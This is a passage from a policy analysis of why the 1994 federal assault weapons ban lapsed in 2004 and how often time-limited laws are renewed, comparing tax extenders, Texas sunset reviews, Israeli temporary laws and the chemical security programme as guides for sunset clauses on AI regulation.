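In 2004 the NRA needed to keep Congress from acting. In late July it asked its members to tell their representatives and senators to oppose Castle's bill, Feinstein's bill and any other attempt to extend the ban. It had not yet endorsed a presidential candidate, and Feinstein accused it of waiting until Bush had let the ban expire. Chris Cox, its chief lobbyist, said the endorsement did not depend on this issue alone. Bush had promised to sign an extension, but according to Kuhn, the NRA was content with his stance because he had not pushed for one.

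Memories of the 1994 elections made the NRA's opposition more threatening. Democrats lost the House that November for the first time in 40 years, two months after Clinton signed the ban, and Brooks lost his seat even though he had fought the ban. *What, Assault Rifles Are Back?*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial from the time of the expiry, credited the NRA with helping to remove 53 Democrats. The NPR article lists other causes too, including a trade agreement, higher taxes and a scandal at the House bank. But many Democrats believed that gun control had lost them the House, and later the 2000 presidential election. Kuhn reports that they did not take up renewal until it was almost too late, because they feared losing another election.

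Gun-control supporters disagreed about whether renewal was worth having. Feinstein argued that the ban was working. She cited figures showing that assault weapons' share of the guns traced to crimes had fallen by about two-thirds since before the ban, although researchers disputed what such traces could prove. In a statement on the day the ban expired, the Violence Policy Center (2004) estimated that manufacturers had produced more than a million assault weapons since 1994 by making slight cosmetic changes to the banned designs, and said that "mere renewal would have done little" to stop them. Rand had already told Kuhn, "It doesn't matter if it expires." The center wanted Congress to pass the stricter bill instead, though that bill had even less chance in a Republican House.

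According to the Christian Science Monitor, disagreements over tactics had hurt the campaign for renewal. The disagreements probably didn't change the result, since House leaders were unlikely to give way to a more united movement. But they made the ban harder to defend, because Republicans were also saying the 1994 law was too watered down to matter.

Some of that weakness went back to a concession Feinstein made in 1993 to help her seek votes in the Senate. She gave up the firearms bureau's power to ban new models, which left the government without a quick way to respond when manufacturers redesigned their guns to pass the two-feature test. Ten years later, the redesigned guns gave opponents an argument for letting the ban expire and some of its natural supporters a reason not to fight for it. McCarthy called the expiry "immoral", but even she defended the law only as the bill that Congress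 had "unfortunately hammered out 10 years ago".

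## Whether the ban would have survived without the clause

If Congress had made the assault weapons ban permanent in 1994, it would very probably have outlasted 2004. Opponents tried to repeal it in 1996, when they had a large majority in the House, and failed. In 2004 House leaders ended it by not holding a vote to renew it.

Public support for the ban changed little between 1995 and 2004. In a December 1995 Senate speech, *Ban on Military-Style Weapons*, Feinstein (1995) cited a Los Angeles Times poll in which 72 percent of Americans wanted to keep the ban. The Annenberg figure for renewal in 2004 was 68 percent. The extension also won a majority in the Senate, though NRA-ILA (2004) pointed out that it received four fewer votes than the original amendment had in 1993. The House, however, had turned against the ban in the 1994 elections, almost ten years before the ban lapsed.

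### The House votes for repeal in 1996

After Republicans won Congress in November 1994, the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, promised the NRA a House vote on repealing the ban. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *House Assault on Weapons Ban*, the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 changed public opinion about gun laws, and Republican leaders postponed the vote. When they scheduled it for March 1996, many of their members objected to going on record in an election year. Peter Torkildsen, a Massachusetts Republican, called the timing "ludicrous".

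On March 22 the House passed the repeal bill, H.R. 125, by 239 votes to 173. Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 958* (1996) confirms the tally. The Roanoke Times' *House Blasts Gun Ban* (1996) gives the party split as 183 Republicans and 56 Democrats in favour, with 42 Republicans and 130 Democrats against. Bernie Sanders, an independent, cast the remaining no vote. Michael Castle, who would introduce the House extension bill in 2004, also voted no. Republican leaders had added longer mandatory prison terms for gun crimes to make the bill easier to defend. The bill would also have cancelled the study of the ban's effects, a year before the Attorney General had to report.

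The bill then faced threats of a filibuster and a veto. Feinstein had promised "the mother of all filibusters" if repeal reached the Senate. The day before the House vote, Clinton (1996) promised in a *Statement of Administration Policy* to veto H.R. 125 "or any other legislation repealing the ban". With 412 members voting, an override would have needed 275 votes in the House, 36 more than repeal received.

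Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, wavered on repeal for more than a year. In January 1995 he said it would not pass the Senate. In March, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Dole Pledges To Repeal '94 Weapons Ban*, he told the NRA he hoped to have a bill on Clinton's desk by summer, which suggested he had found the votes. But in May he asked senators to agree not to offer assault weapons amendments to a terrorism bill. Gun Owners of America's *Summary Of House Debate* called this a betrayal, because it closed off a way to attach repeal to a bill that was likely to pass. By March 1996 Dole was "not optimistic that there is sufficient support in the Senate" (Dole 1996, *Assault Weapons Ban*). The Senate never took up the House bill, and in July Dole, then running for president, dropped repeal from his agenda.

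### Counting votes in later Congresses

If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have had five more Congresses in which to repeal it by the end of 2006. At least one veto point would probably have stopped them in each.

| Congress | House majority | Senate majority | President | Main obstacle to repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Republican | Republican | Clinton | Filibuster and veto |
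| 1997–98 | Republican | Republican | Clinton | Veto |
| 1999–2000 | Republican | Republican | Clinton | Veto |
| 2001–02 | Republican | Democratic for about 18 months | Bush | Senate agenda, then filibuster |
| 2003–04 | Republican | Republican | Bush | Filibuster, with about 47 votes for repeal |
| 2005–06 | Republican | Republican | Bush | Filibuster, with at most about 53 votes for repeal |

Repeal would have been most likely in the last two Congresses, because Republicans controlled both chambers and Bush might well have signed a repeal despite having endorsed the ban. Opponents would still have needed 60 senators to end a filibuster. The NRA-ILA copy of the March 2004 roll call shows 47 senators (41 Republicans and six Democrats) against extending the ban, 13 short of that threshold. Support for repeal may have been even lower, since a senator willing to let a ban expire might not vote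 to repeal one.

The elections of November 2004 helped the ban's opponents, but not enough to overcome a filibuster against repeal. Republicans won the seats of five Democrats who had voted for the extension. If all five newcomers had favoured repeal, along with Tim Johnson, the one senator who missed the March vote, opponents would have had 53 votes. The ban's supporters would have had 47, six more than they needed to keep a filibuster going.

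This count may make a permanent ban look safer than it would have been. After 1996 the NRA could wait for the expiry date, so the lack of later repeal attempts is weak evidence of how hard it would have fought a permanent ban once Bush took office. Republican leaders could also have put repeal into a government funding bill and dared Democrats to block it. Saving the ban would then have required 41 senators to risk a government shutdown, and the 2004 roll call doesn't show whether that many would have. Allowing for both possibilities, a reasonable guess is that a permanent ban would have had about a 90 percent chance of lasting through 2006.

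### Other explanations for the lapse

Observers have also attributed the ban's end to the strength of the gun lobby, the memory of the 1994 elections, the ease of redesigning banned guns and the lack of measurable results. All of these made renewal harder, but most were already present in 1996 and did not end the ban then.

Repeal was the NRA's top legislative priority in 1996. Martin Meehan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said during the debate that the group had given more than $3.5 million in political contributions in recent years, mostly to Republicans. The House voted for repeal, but the law didn't change. In 2004 the NRA had allies in the same positions, and this time they only had to let the ban expire.

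The 1994 elections made Democrats reluctant to campaign for renewal. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Clinton Gun Ban Both Cause, Victim Of Dems' Loss Of Power* (2004) counted at least 20 congressional Democrats who voted for the bill and then lost their seats, including Speaker Tom Foley. That count doesn't show how many lost because of the ban. Clinton later complained, in remarks that NRA-ILA (2019) quoted and disputed, that the gun lobby used those defeats to scare lawmakers of both parties into "maintaining the status quo". But Republicans had electoral worries too, since most voters liked the ban, and in 1996 they were the ones who wanted to avoid a vote. Members of both parties therefore had reasons to leave the issue alone. Their inaction would have kept a permanent ban in place, but because of the sunset clause, it let this one expire.

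Redesigned weapons also weakened the push for both renewal and repeal. Dole said in 1996 that at least half of the banned weapons were already on sale again with only minor modification. By 2004 this had left some gun-control groups indifferent to renewal. Repeal was also less urgent, because a company that could sell nearly the same rifle had less to gain from ending the ban. A permanent ban could have survived its supporters' indifference, since they would not have had to pass a bill to keep it.

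Doubts about the ban's results also came early. Bob Wise, a West Virginia Democrat, said in the Congressional Record (1996) that he had voted for repeal because the ban had made little difference and had led to only one prosecution. The House passed the repeal bill before either of the two government-funded studies of the ban appeared, so their findings cannot explain the vote.

### What the government's studies found

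In 1997, Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper completed the study that Congress had required, and they summarized the results in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (1999). They found that prices of the banned guns and magazines rose by more than 50 percent while Congress debated the ban. Production of five groups of assault weapons and their legal substitutes rose from an average of about 91,000 a year to about 204,000 in 1994. The ban exempted guns made before it took effect, so more than an extra year's supply was in circulation when it began. Prices then fell sharply.

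To measure criminal use, Roth and Koper counted how often police asked the federal firearms bureau to trace an assault weapon's sales history. These requests fell 20 percent between 1994 and 1995. Requests for all guns fell 11 percent over the same period, so roughly half of the drop reflected a general decline in requests rather than the ban.

Roth and Koper then looked for an effect on murder. Using data from 42 states for 1980 to 1995, they projected what each state's gun murder rate would have been in 1995 without the ban, adjusting for existing trends, demographic and economic changes, and other new crime policies. In the 15 states that remained in their final comparison, gun murders were 6.7 percent below the projection, but the difference could have been due to chance. With one year of data after the ban, the method could not reliably have detected even a 20 percent fall, and they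 thought an effect that large was highly improbable because criminals rarely used the banned guns. They also found no decline in the number of victims per gun murder incident or in the number of victims with multiple wounds.

The study's deadline made an inconclusive result almost inevitable, because it left the researchers with at most 24 months of data on a law that exempted every existing gun and magazine. They recommended a longer study, and the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, paid for one.

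Using data up to 2003, Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) found in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* that assault weapons' share of gun crimes fell by 17 to 72 percent after the ban in the six cities they examined. Most of the fall came from assault pistols, with no clear decline in the use of assault rifles. Criminals used other guns with large magazines as much as before, or more, at least through the late 1990s. This mattered because assault weapons had accounted for only about 2 percent of gun crimes before the ban, according to most studies, and guns with large magazines for 14 to 26 percent.

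The exemption for existing large magazines probably limited the ban's effect. Industry sources estimated that the country had 25 million of these magazines in 1995, and importers brought in another 4.7 million older ones by 2000. Koper and colleagues concluded that they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the recent fall in gun violence. If Congress renewed it, they expected effects that were "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement". But they also said it was too early for a final judgement, because the supply of exempt magazines would take years to run down. They thought a lasting fall in the use of large magazines could noticeably reduce the number of people shot. In one city, attacks with more than ten shots fired made up 3 percent of gunfire incidents and produced almost 5 percent of the victims.

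### How each side used the evidence

Supporters of the ban relied on trace data. In 1995 Feinstein told the Senate that 19 named assault weapons had accounted for 8.2 percent of traces in 1993, and that all assault weapons together had accounted for 4.3 percent since the ban. In March 1996 the Department of Justice credited the 1994 crime law with an 18 percent cut in assault weapons traced to crime. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents replied that traces were unreliable indicators of which guns criminals used, since police did not trace every gun they recovered. Later figures from individual cities partly vindicated the supporters, because they were based on the guns police recovered and also showed a fall, though less use of assault weapons did not mean fewer shootings.

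Opponents relied on the lack of a measurable effect on violence. A month before the ban expired, The Washington Times (2004) obtained the second study, which the government had not yet released, and reported that renewal "likely will achieve little", but also included the researchers' warning that it was too early for a definitive assessment. NRA-ILA's *Top 10 Reasons The Clinton Gun Ban Was Allowed To Expire* (2004) went further, claiming that the ban "had no effect on crime". It cited a review by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that review had found "insufficient evidence" to judge any of the gun laws it examined, which does not show that the ban was ineffective.

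The dispute gave House leaders a respectable reason not to act, and stronger results might have won over a few members. But the expiry did not depend on the evidence, so the leaders did not have to show that the ban had failed. Supporters had to win a new vote with a study that predicted small benefits. If the ban had been permanent, opponents would have had to win a majority for repeal with the same study, despite its warning that ending the ban might lead to more shootings.

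### What later research adds

RAND (2026), a research organization, published the fifth and final scheduled edition of its review of gun policy research in January 2026, drawing on 207 studies. NRA-ILA (2026), which opposes such bans, quotes RAND's conclusion that the evidence on assault weapon bans and mass shootings is inconclusive, but that there is limited evidence that bans on large magazines reduce mass shootings and deaths in them. In 2018, RAND had found no qualifying studies showing that bans on either assault weapons or large magazines reduced any of the outcomes it examined. It raised its rating for magazine bans to "limited evidence" in *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023).

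A 2021 policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government reached a similar conclusion. It found no causal relationship between state assault weapon bans and the rate of mass public shootings, but found bans on large magazines promising as a way to reduce the number of victims.

Lundberg, Fox and colleagues (2024) give the most favourable estimate for the federal ban. In *Public Mass Shootings*, they studied 184 shootings between 1966 and 2022 in which at least four people died. They fitted separate trends to the years before, during and after the ban, then projected what would have happened if the law had been different. They estimate that the ban prevented about five such shootings, and that keeping it until 2022 might have prevented up to 38 more.

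The figure of 38 is fragile. These shootings happened about 1.9 times a year before the ban, 3.4 times a year during it and 5.3 times a year afterwards. Because the average rose during the ban, the case for it depends on the downward trend within its ten years. The projection extends that short trend for another 18 years, and Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty grows with each year. They did not control for gun sales or changes in media coverage. They also used five-year moving averages, which count the same shooting in several successive data points and can make a trend look more certain than it is.

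The evidence for the magazine limit has improved somewhat since 2004, but the evidence for the list of banned guns is still weak. A renewal that kept only the magazine limit would have been easier to defend on these findings, but most of them came long after the law lapsed.

### Attempts to restore the ban

Since September 2004, the ban's supporters have faced the obstacles that its opponents faced in 1996. Feinstein tried to restore the ban after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, but Talking Points Memo reported that the Senate rejected her amendment 60 to 40. Her amendment received 12 fewer votes than the extension had in 2004, even though Michigan Public (2019) noted that polls after each wave of shootings kept finding large majorities for a ban.

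The House passed a new ban in 2022, as Butler Eagle's *House passes semi-automatic gun ban after 18-year lapse* reported, but it did not become law. A House majority had also failed to repeal the original ban in 1996.

The current Congress, with Republican majorities in both chambers, has not restored the ban either. The Democrats' gains in the 2026 elections improve its prospects only slightly, because they will still be short of 60 Senate votes. A ban would also need the signature of President Trump, who said in 2019 that there was "no political appetite" for new restrictions on assault weapons.

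The courts could decide whether a ban survives without any action by Congress. On December 2, 2026, the Supreme Court heard challenges to bans in Connecticut and the Chicago area, and CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) described the justices as closely divided. The decision could affect about a dozen states, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court seems split on whether assault weapons bans violate the Second Amendment* (2026). Federal courts upheld the 1994 ban while it was in force, but a permanent version would now face the same constitutional risk as the state bans.

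The 2013 vote also makes it harder to say how long a permanent ban would have lasted beyond 2006. Sixty senators opposed restoring the ban, the number needed to end a filibuster. Repeal would still have failed that year, because President Obama wanted the ban back and could have vetoed it. But Republicans again held the House, the Senate and the White House in 2017, and a permanent ban could have ended then if 60 senators had been ready to repeal it. Some senators who refused to revive a lapsed ban might, however, have hesitated to repeal one that had been in force for more than 20 years.

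### Limits of the comparison

The assault weapons ban is a single law, so it cannot show how often expiry dates end rules that would otherwise survive. It is also an extreme case, because few subjects divide Congress as reliably as guns do. The same clause might have changed nothing on a subject where the parties mostly agree.

Comparing the ban with a permanent version also assumes that Congress would have passed one. If the ten-year limit won the deciding vote in the House, there would have been no ban without the clause that ended it in 2004.

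## How often time-limited laws are renewed

Congress renews most of its expiring tax breaks and keeps funding hundreds of programmes whose authorizations have run out. The lapse of the assault weapons ban looks unusual compared with those tax breaks, but it would look ordinary in Israel, where parliament has let most of its temporary laws end.

Calculating an overall renewal rate for federal law would require a full list of expiring provisions. The House Office of the Clerk's *Expiration of Authorizations of Programs* (2024) describes significant obstacles to compiling even a complete list of programmes and their expiry dates. Existing figures cover particular kinds of law and define renewal in different ways.

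### Tax breaks

The best-known evidence of frequent renewal comes from "tax extenders", temporary tax provisions that Congress regularly extends as a group, often for only a year or two. Sherlock (2022) found in the Congressional Research Service report *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions* that recent packages generally included all or nearly all of the provisions then expiring. The 2015 package extended or made permanent 52 such provisions, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Tax Extenders Impact and Evolution in U.S. Fiscal Policy*.

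These counts treat a provision as renewed even if it lapsed first. In February 2018 Congress extended nearly all the tax provisions that had expired at the end of 2016, but most of the extensions ran only to the end of 2017, so they had already ended when they became law (Sherlock 2018, *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2017*). Bloomberg Government's *Expired Tax Breaks Spur Corporate Push for Retroactive Fixes* (2026) reports that Congress has regularly let such provisions lapse for a year or longer before reviving them.

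The work opportunity tax credit, which rewarded employers for hiring people such as ex-felons and certain veterans, expired at the end of 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2025*, 2026). On October 30, 2026, more than 470 business organizations joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in asking Congress to renew it retroactively from January 1 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber, Others Urge Congress to Extend the Work Opportunity Tax Credit*, 2026). If Congress agrees, employers can claim the credit for people they hired during the gap. Congress can't renew a lapsed ban retroactively, because the Constitution forbids it to punish people for something that was legal when they did it.

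Congress sometimes lets an extender expire. It ended tax incentives for ethanol after 2011. The Government Accountability Office had already found that they duplicated a federal mandate to use renewable fuel and did not increase consumption. The next big package of extensions also left out six other provisions, including a credit for refined coal. Congress had extended most of the six several times.

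Counting only "tax extenders" also overstates how often Congress renews temporary tax provisions in general. A tax break is called an extender only after Congress has repeatedly extended it, so the count leaves out any that end on their first expiry date. According to Sherlock, most of the temporary tax provisions passed in response to COVID-19 had expired by September 2022. Congress also let a payroll tax cut enacted after the 2008 financial crisis expire, but kept extending a tax exemption for forgiven mortgage debt from the same period.

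### Programmes that outlive their authorizations

The number of expired authorizations of appropriations has grown. The Congressional Budget Office counted 1,046 that had expired before fiscal year 2020 (CBO 2020) and 1,264 before fiscal year 2024. In its August 2026 report, it counted 1,447 that had expired before fiscal year 2026 and another 308 due to expire during that year.

Programmes can run for decades after their authorization expires. CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* estimates that 49 percent of the authorizations on that year's list had expired at least ten years earlier, the oldest of them in 1980. Of the $516 billion that CBO linked to expired authorizations, $320 billion went to activities whose authorization had expired more than a decade before. Just 24 laws accounted for $470 billion of the $516 billion.

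These figures cannot be used to calculate a renewal rate, because an authorization drops off the list when Congress renews it. If continued funding counts as survival, at least 35 percent of the authorizations on the 2026 list were for activities that survived. The true share is probably higher, because CBO counts funding only where it can clearly match an appropriation to an authorization, and an agency may have money for a programme without such a match.

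### State agencies under sunset review

Texas has one of the longest-running state sunset systems. Under a 1977 law, most state agencies close on a set date, usually twelve years after their last review, unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public first reviews each agency and recommends whether to keep, change, merge or abolish it.

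The Texas legislature has kept most of the agencies it has reviewed, usually with changes. In several hundred reviews over more than four decades, it has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and merged around 50 more into other agencies. The rules a merged agency enforced usually remain in force, so a count of closed agencies overstates how many duties ended.

Even an agency that nearly everyone wants can come close to lapsing. In 2017 the bill to continue the Texas Medical Board and four other licensing boards was held up by a fight over other legislation, and the governor had to call a special session to renew them. Two years later the legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board and the law that required plumbers to hold a licence. The commission had recommended moving the licensing to another agency, but the House rejected the bill to do so, and the session ended without an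 alternative. Plumbers campaigned to keep the law. Governor Greg Abbott used emergency powers tied to the recovery from Hurricane Harvey to keep the board open, and the legislature renewed the board in 2021.

The plumbing law is a closer comparison for an AI licensing rule than any tax break, because its expiry date applied to the licensing requirement itself. The law nearly lapsed because of a disagreement over who should run the licensing system, even though few people wanted unlicensed plumbing. An emergency power that happened to be available kept it in force.

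Sunset review can be useful even when the renewal rate is high. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Jones and Quandt (2025) compared state systems and found that sunset dates for agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, although the size of the gains varied a good deal between states. Sunset dates for individual rules helped only where legislators carried out a genuine review and the rule really would lapse if they did nothing. Jones and Quandt warn that the dates become "symbolic deadlines" where nobody believes the rule will lapse.

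### Temporary laws in Israel

The strongest evidence that temporary laws usually end comes from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, reports that most of the temporary laws studied had expired, and says this challenges the common assumption that "the sun rarely sets on sunset legislation". The study also found that temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of all laws passed by the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.41 percent of those passed by the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015.

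The Knesset study is better evidence than the record of tax extenders in one respect, because it covered temporary laws of many kinds, including those that ended at their first expiry date. But a temporary law may expire because the need for it has passed, rather than because its supporters tried and failed to renew it. The Knesset also has only one chamber, where a government with a majority can usually pass what it wants, so blocked renewals probably explain fewer lapses there than in Congress.

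Some Israeli temporary laws have lasted for years. *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) describes a provision that let security guards take their work firearms home, which the public security minister had repeatedly extended for five years without needing a new law. A Supreme Court justice asked the state's lawyer, "How long does a temporary provision remain temporary?" The Knesset has renewed the state of emergency declared in 1948 every year since. Bar-Siman-Tov and colleagues also found 68 temporary laws whose wording left it unclear how long they were valid.

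### The case that temporary laws become permanent

Several American legal scholars have argued that an expiry date tends to make a law last. In *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, Eyal-Cohen (2021) bases the argument on path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to make it harder to change course later. Each renewal of a subsidy gives its recipients more reason to defend it and makes another renewal look normal.

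Eyal-Cohen's main example is the research credit, which reduces companies' taxes according to how much they spend on research. Congress created it in 1981 as a limited response to a temporary problem. The credit then grew in size and scope as Congress repeatedly let it lapse, extended it and revived it retroactively. Eyal-Cohen traces how it gained support from industry leaders, trade associations, non-profit organizations and federal agencies. Congress renewed the credit 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders*.

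A run of 16 renewals is likely only if each renewal is very likely. If Congress had a 90 percent chance of renewing the credit each time, independently of earlier renewals, the chance of 16 renewals in a row would be 0.9^16, or about 19 percent. An even chance of 16 in a row would require a probability of about 96 percent each time. Eyal-Cohen chose the credit because it had lasted, so the example shows that serial renewal can happen and how it works, but not how often it happens. Eyal-Cohen also recognizes that many temporary laws expire, and lists the assault weapons ban among them.

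Kysar puts more weight on Congress's motives. Official cost estimates normally cover a fixed number of years, so a tax cut that expires early looks cheaper and is easier to fit within budget rules. Congress can later renew the cut, and because it enforces its own budget rules, it can set them aside if they would be an obstacle. Congressional staff listed 18 tax provisions due to expire in 1990 and 69 due to expire in 2010. Kysar also argues that pressure from interest groups often keeps legislators from acting on what they have learned about a law by the time it expires. Kysar therefore recommends a presumption against temporary laws, though a weaker one for emergencies and experiments.

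This account fits tax cuts better than it fits the assault weapons ban. Sponsors of a tax cut add an expiry date to make their own measure look cheaper, and they expect to renew it, whereas Feinstein added one to the ban as a concession to its critics. Eyal-Cohen also questions the claim that legislators keep laws temporary so they can keep extracting favours from interest groups. If that were their aim, they would have little reason to let so many temporary laws expire or to make others permanent, as they did with the research credit.

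*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) extends the argument to laws that restrict liberty. It argues that an expiry date makes a security law easier to pass because it reassures legislators who worry that the law goes too far. When the date arrives, Congress renews the law without correcting it, partly because the president has so much influence over counterterrorism policy. Legislators who insist on an expiry date may therefore help to entrench the powers they wanted to limit. The 2006 renewal of the USA PATRIOT Act supports this view. It passed the Senate 89 to 10 and the House 280 to 138, and it made several of the Act's temporary provisions permanent (Viswanathan, 2007, *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*).

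Later events qualify Berman's conclusion. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine*, written the day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015, notes that Congress had renewed Section 215, a surveillance power, seven times before reforming it. The article credits the reform to the approaching expiry date and Edward Snowden's disclosures about how the government used the power, and argues that neither would have been enough alone. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that expiry dates would also have improved the open-ended authorizations of military force that Congress passed in 2001 and 2002, almost certainly by narrowing the powers over time. This prediction is untested because those laws had no expiry dates, but permanent laws can also entrench mistakes.

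The Israeli finding and the American thesis conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on counts of different things. Suppose a legislature passes ten temporary laws, lets nine end on their first expiry date and renews the tenth 16 times. Ninety percent of the laws ended at the first opportunity, but the legislature renewed a law on 16 of the 25 expiry dates, or 64 percent. Counting laws suggests that temporary laws usually end, while counting expiry dates suggests that legislatures usually renew them. Someone about to pass a new temporary law needs the first figure, while the second is more useful for judging a law that Congress has already renewed several times.

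### Why no single rate carries over to AI rules

A pooled renewal rate depends mainly on which laws it includes. If Congress renewed 90 percent of 80 tax breaks and 30 percent of 20 contested regulatory duties, the pooled rate would be 78 percent. That figure would badly mislead anyone planning around one of the duties.

Some laws have a soft expiry, meaning that Congress can keep what they authorised going, such as a research programme, by continuing to fund it. Renewal rates are higher when researchers count this funding as renewal. Funding cannot, however, keep a company's audit duty in force after it expires.

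Tax breaks also have unusually determined defenders. Viswanathan explains that extenders benefit narrow groups, which have a strong reason to organize around renewal, while taxpayers in general bear the cost. A duty on frontier developers would reverse this pattern. A few companies would bear most of the cost, while the public, which is harder to organize, would share the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. Companies do sometimes defend the rules that bind them, as the Texas plumbers did, especially when a licence keeps out competitors. A developer that had already paid to comply might want its rivals bound as well. But a regulated industry may not lobby for renewal as reliably as the recipients of a tax credit do.

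Legislators also choose which laws get expiry dates, so the laws in these counts are not a random sample. They put dates on tax cuts to reduce the official cost, on emergency measures because they expect the emergency to pass, and on disputed measures to win votes. In *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) found that Israeli governments used temporary laws for various practical reasons, but also to get past opposition. Some Knesset members said they would support a measure as a temporary law but oppose it as a permanent one. Some of the difference in renewal rates between tax breaks and disputed duties would therefore exist even if expiry dates had no effect.

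For the same reason, a renewal rate cannot show how much an expiry date changes a law's prospects. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar laws that had no expiry date, and those laws may change too. The Tax Policy Center's *Why The Senate's Efforts To Make Corporate Tax Cuts Permanent May Prove Futile* observes that Congress rewrites supposedly permanent tax provisions almost as often as it extends temporary ones. An expiry date may therefore make a tax break only slightly less secure, but it made the assault weapons ban much less secure, because the ban's opponents could not have passed a repeal.

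None of these counts covers only regulatory duties with a hard expiry. The assault weapons ban and the Texas plumbing law are both such duties, but two cases with different outcomes cannot establish a renewal rate. The renewal rate for tax extenders is probably closer to an upper limit than to a fair estimate for an AI duty that the regulated companies oppose. The Israeli record suggests that most temporary laws may end, though many of those laws probably ended because nobody wanted them any more.

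## What separates the laws that lapse from those that are renewed

Nine months before the assault weapons ban expired, the same Congress renewed a different gun ban with little trouble. Close comparisons like this one are more useful than a pooled renewal rate for judging a particular law. The points to compare are what stops at expiry, who immediately loses something, who controls the agenda, whether a must-pass bill is available, and whether fallback authority exists.

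Agenda control and must-pass bills explain most of the outcomes in the eight comparison cases below. The other three points are more useful for explaining how much harm a lapse does than whether it happens.

### Two laws close to the ban

In 1988 Congress banned guns that could slip past airport security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Undetectable Firearms Act*, the law effectively requires a gun to contain at least 3.7 ounces of stainless steel and the main parts of a handgun to show their true shape on an X-ray. Like the assault weapons ban, the act originally had a ten-year limit. Congress extended it in 1998 and again in 2003, when the House passed the renewal on November 5, the Senate passed it on November 25 and President Bush signed it on December 9. *Public Law 108–174* (2003) mainly changed the limit from 15 years to 25.

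The House leaders who allowed that vote refused one on the assault weapons ban the following September. The two laws differed in whom they affected. The 1988 act affected no gun then on the market, which is why the NRA did not oppose it, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. Its lapse would not have given any manufacturer a product back or pleased a large group of owners. When the assault weapons ban ended, companies could sell rifles they had been waiting to sell.

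Evidence that a law works does not explain why some laws are renewed and others lapse. Prosecutors have brought very few cases under the Undetectable Firearms Act. NAAUSA (2024), an association of federal prosecutors, takes the low number as a sign that the act deters people from making undetectable guns, but it could also mean that the act has no effect. Congress renewed the act despite this weak evidence. Weak evidence hurt the assault weapons ban because powerful opponents were looking for reasons to let it expire.

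Congress renewed the act again on the last possible day in 2013. Some members wanted to add rules aimed at 3D-printed guns, but *Public Law 113–57* (2013) only changed "25" to "35". By early 2024 the expiry date had moved to March 8, the same day as a government funding deadline. *Reed, Grassley Lead Effort to Renew the Undetectable Firearms Act*, from Senator Reed's office, quotes a letter in which officials of the major sports leagues warned that a lapse would make stadiums less safe. Congress postponed the expiry by two more weeks and then extended the act until 2031 in a spending law.

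Massachusetts kept its own assault weapons ban, which it had passed in 1998 using the federal definition of an assault weapon. On July 1, 2004, about ten weeks before the federal ban expired, Governor Mitt Romney, a Republican, signed a law making the state ban permanent. *Romney Signs Assault Weapons Ban Extension, Changes in Gun Licensing* (Lambiaso, 2004) described the state ban as tied to the expiring federal law, and iBerkshires' *Romney signs off on permanent assault weapons ban* reported that it was due to end in September.

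NRA-ILA denied this, telling members that the state's wording had never been set to expire and that the bill only tied its references to federal law as it stood in 1994. If so, Massachusetts had less to lose by waiting than its governor suggested. But a court might have had to decide what a reference to a repealed definition meant, and the new law removed that doubt.

The NRA supported the Massachusetts bill because it banned no additional guns and changed gun licensing in ways the group wanted. Democrats who favoured the ban controlled both chambers of the legislature and could pass the bill with a simple majority, so gun owners had more to gain from bargaining than from resisting. In Washington, the federal ban would expire as the NRA wanted if House leaders did nothing.

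### The chemical security programme

The law most like a frontier AI rule covered chemical plants. Its programme, known as CFATS, was meant to prevent a rare catastrophe by supervising a small share of an industry. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to report their holdings. High-risk plants then had to write a security plan that met 18 standards and submit to inspections, normally every two years. According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities counted as high-risk.

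Congress had extended CFATS four times before it lapsed, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. The last extension ran to July 27, 2023. On July 25 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two more years. The next afternoon Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to take up the House bill. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and the Senate left for its summer break. The programme would have expired before the Senate could invoke cloture.

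Paul complained that the responsible Senate committee had held no hearing on CFATS, and argued that the programme burdened companies and duplicated other rules. The duplication claim had some basis. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) notes that GAO had compared eight other federal programmes with CFATS and found some duplicative requirements in six. But *CFATS and Congress* (2023), from the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, argues that Paul's real aim was to win an unrelated amendment that would have made auditors check new bills for overlap with existing federal programmes.

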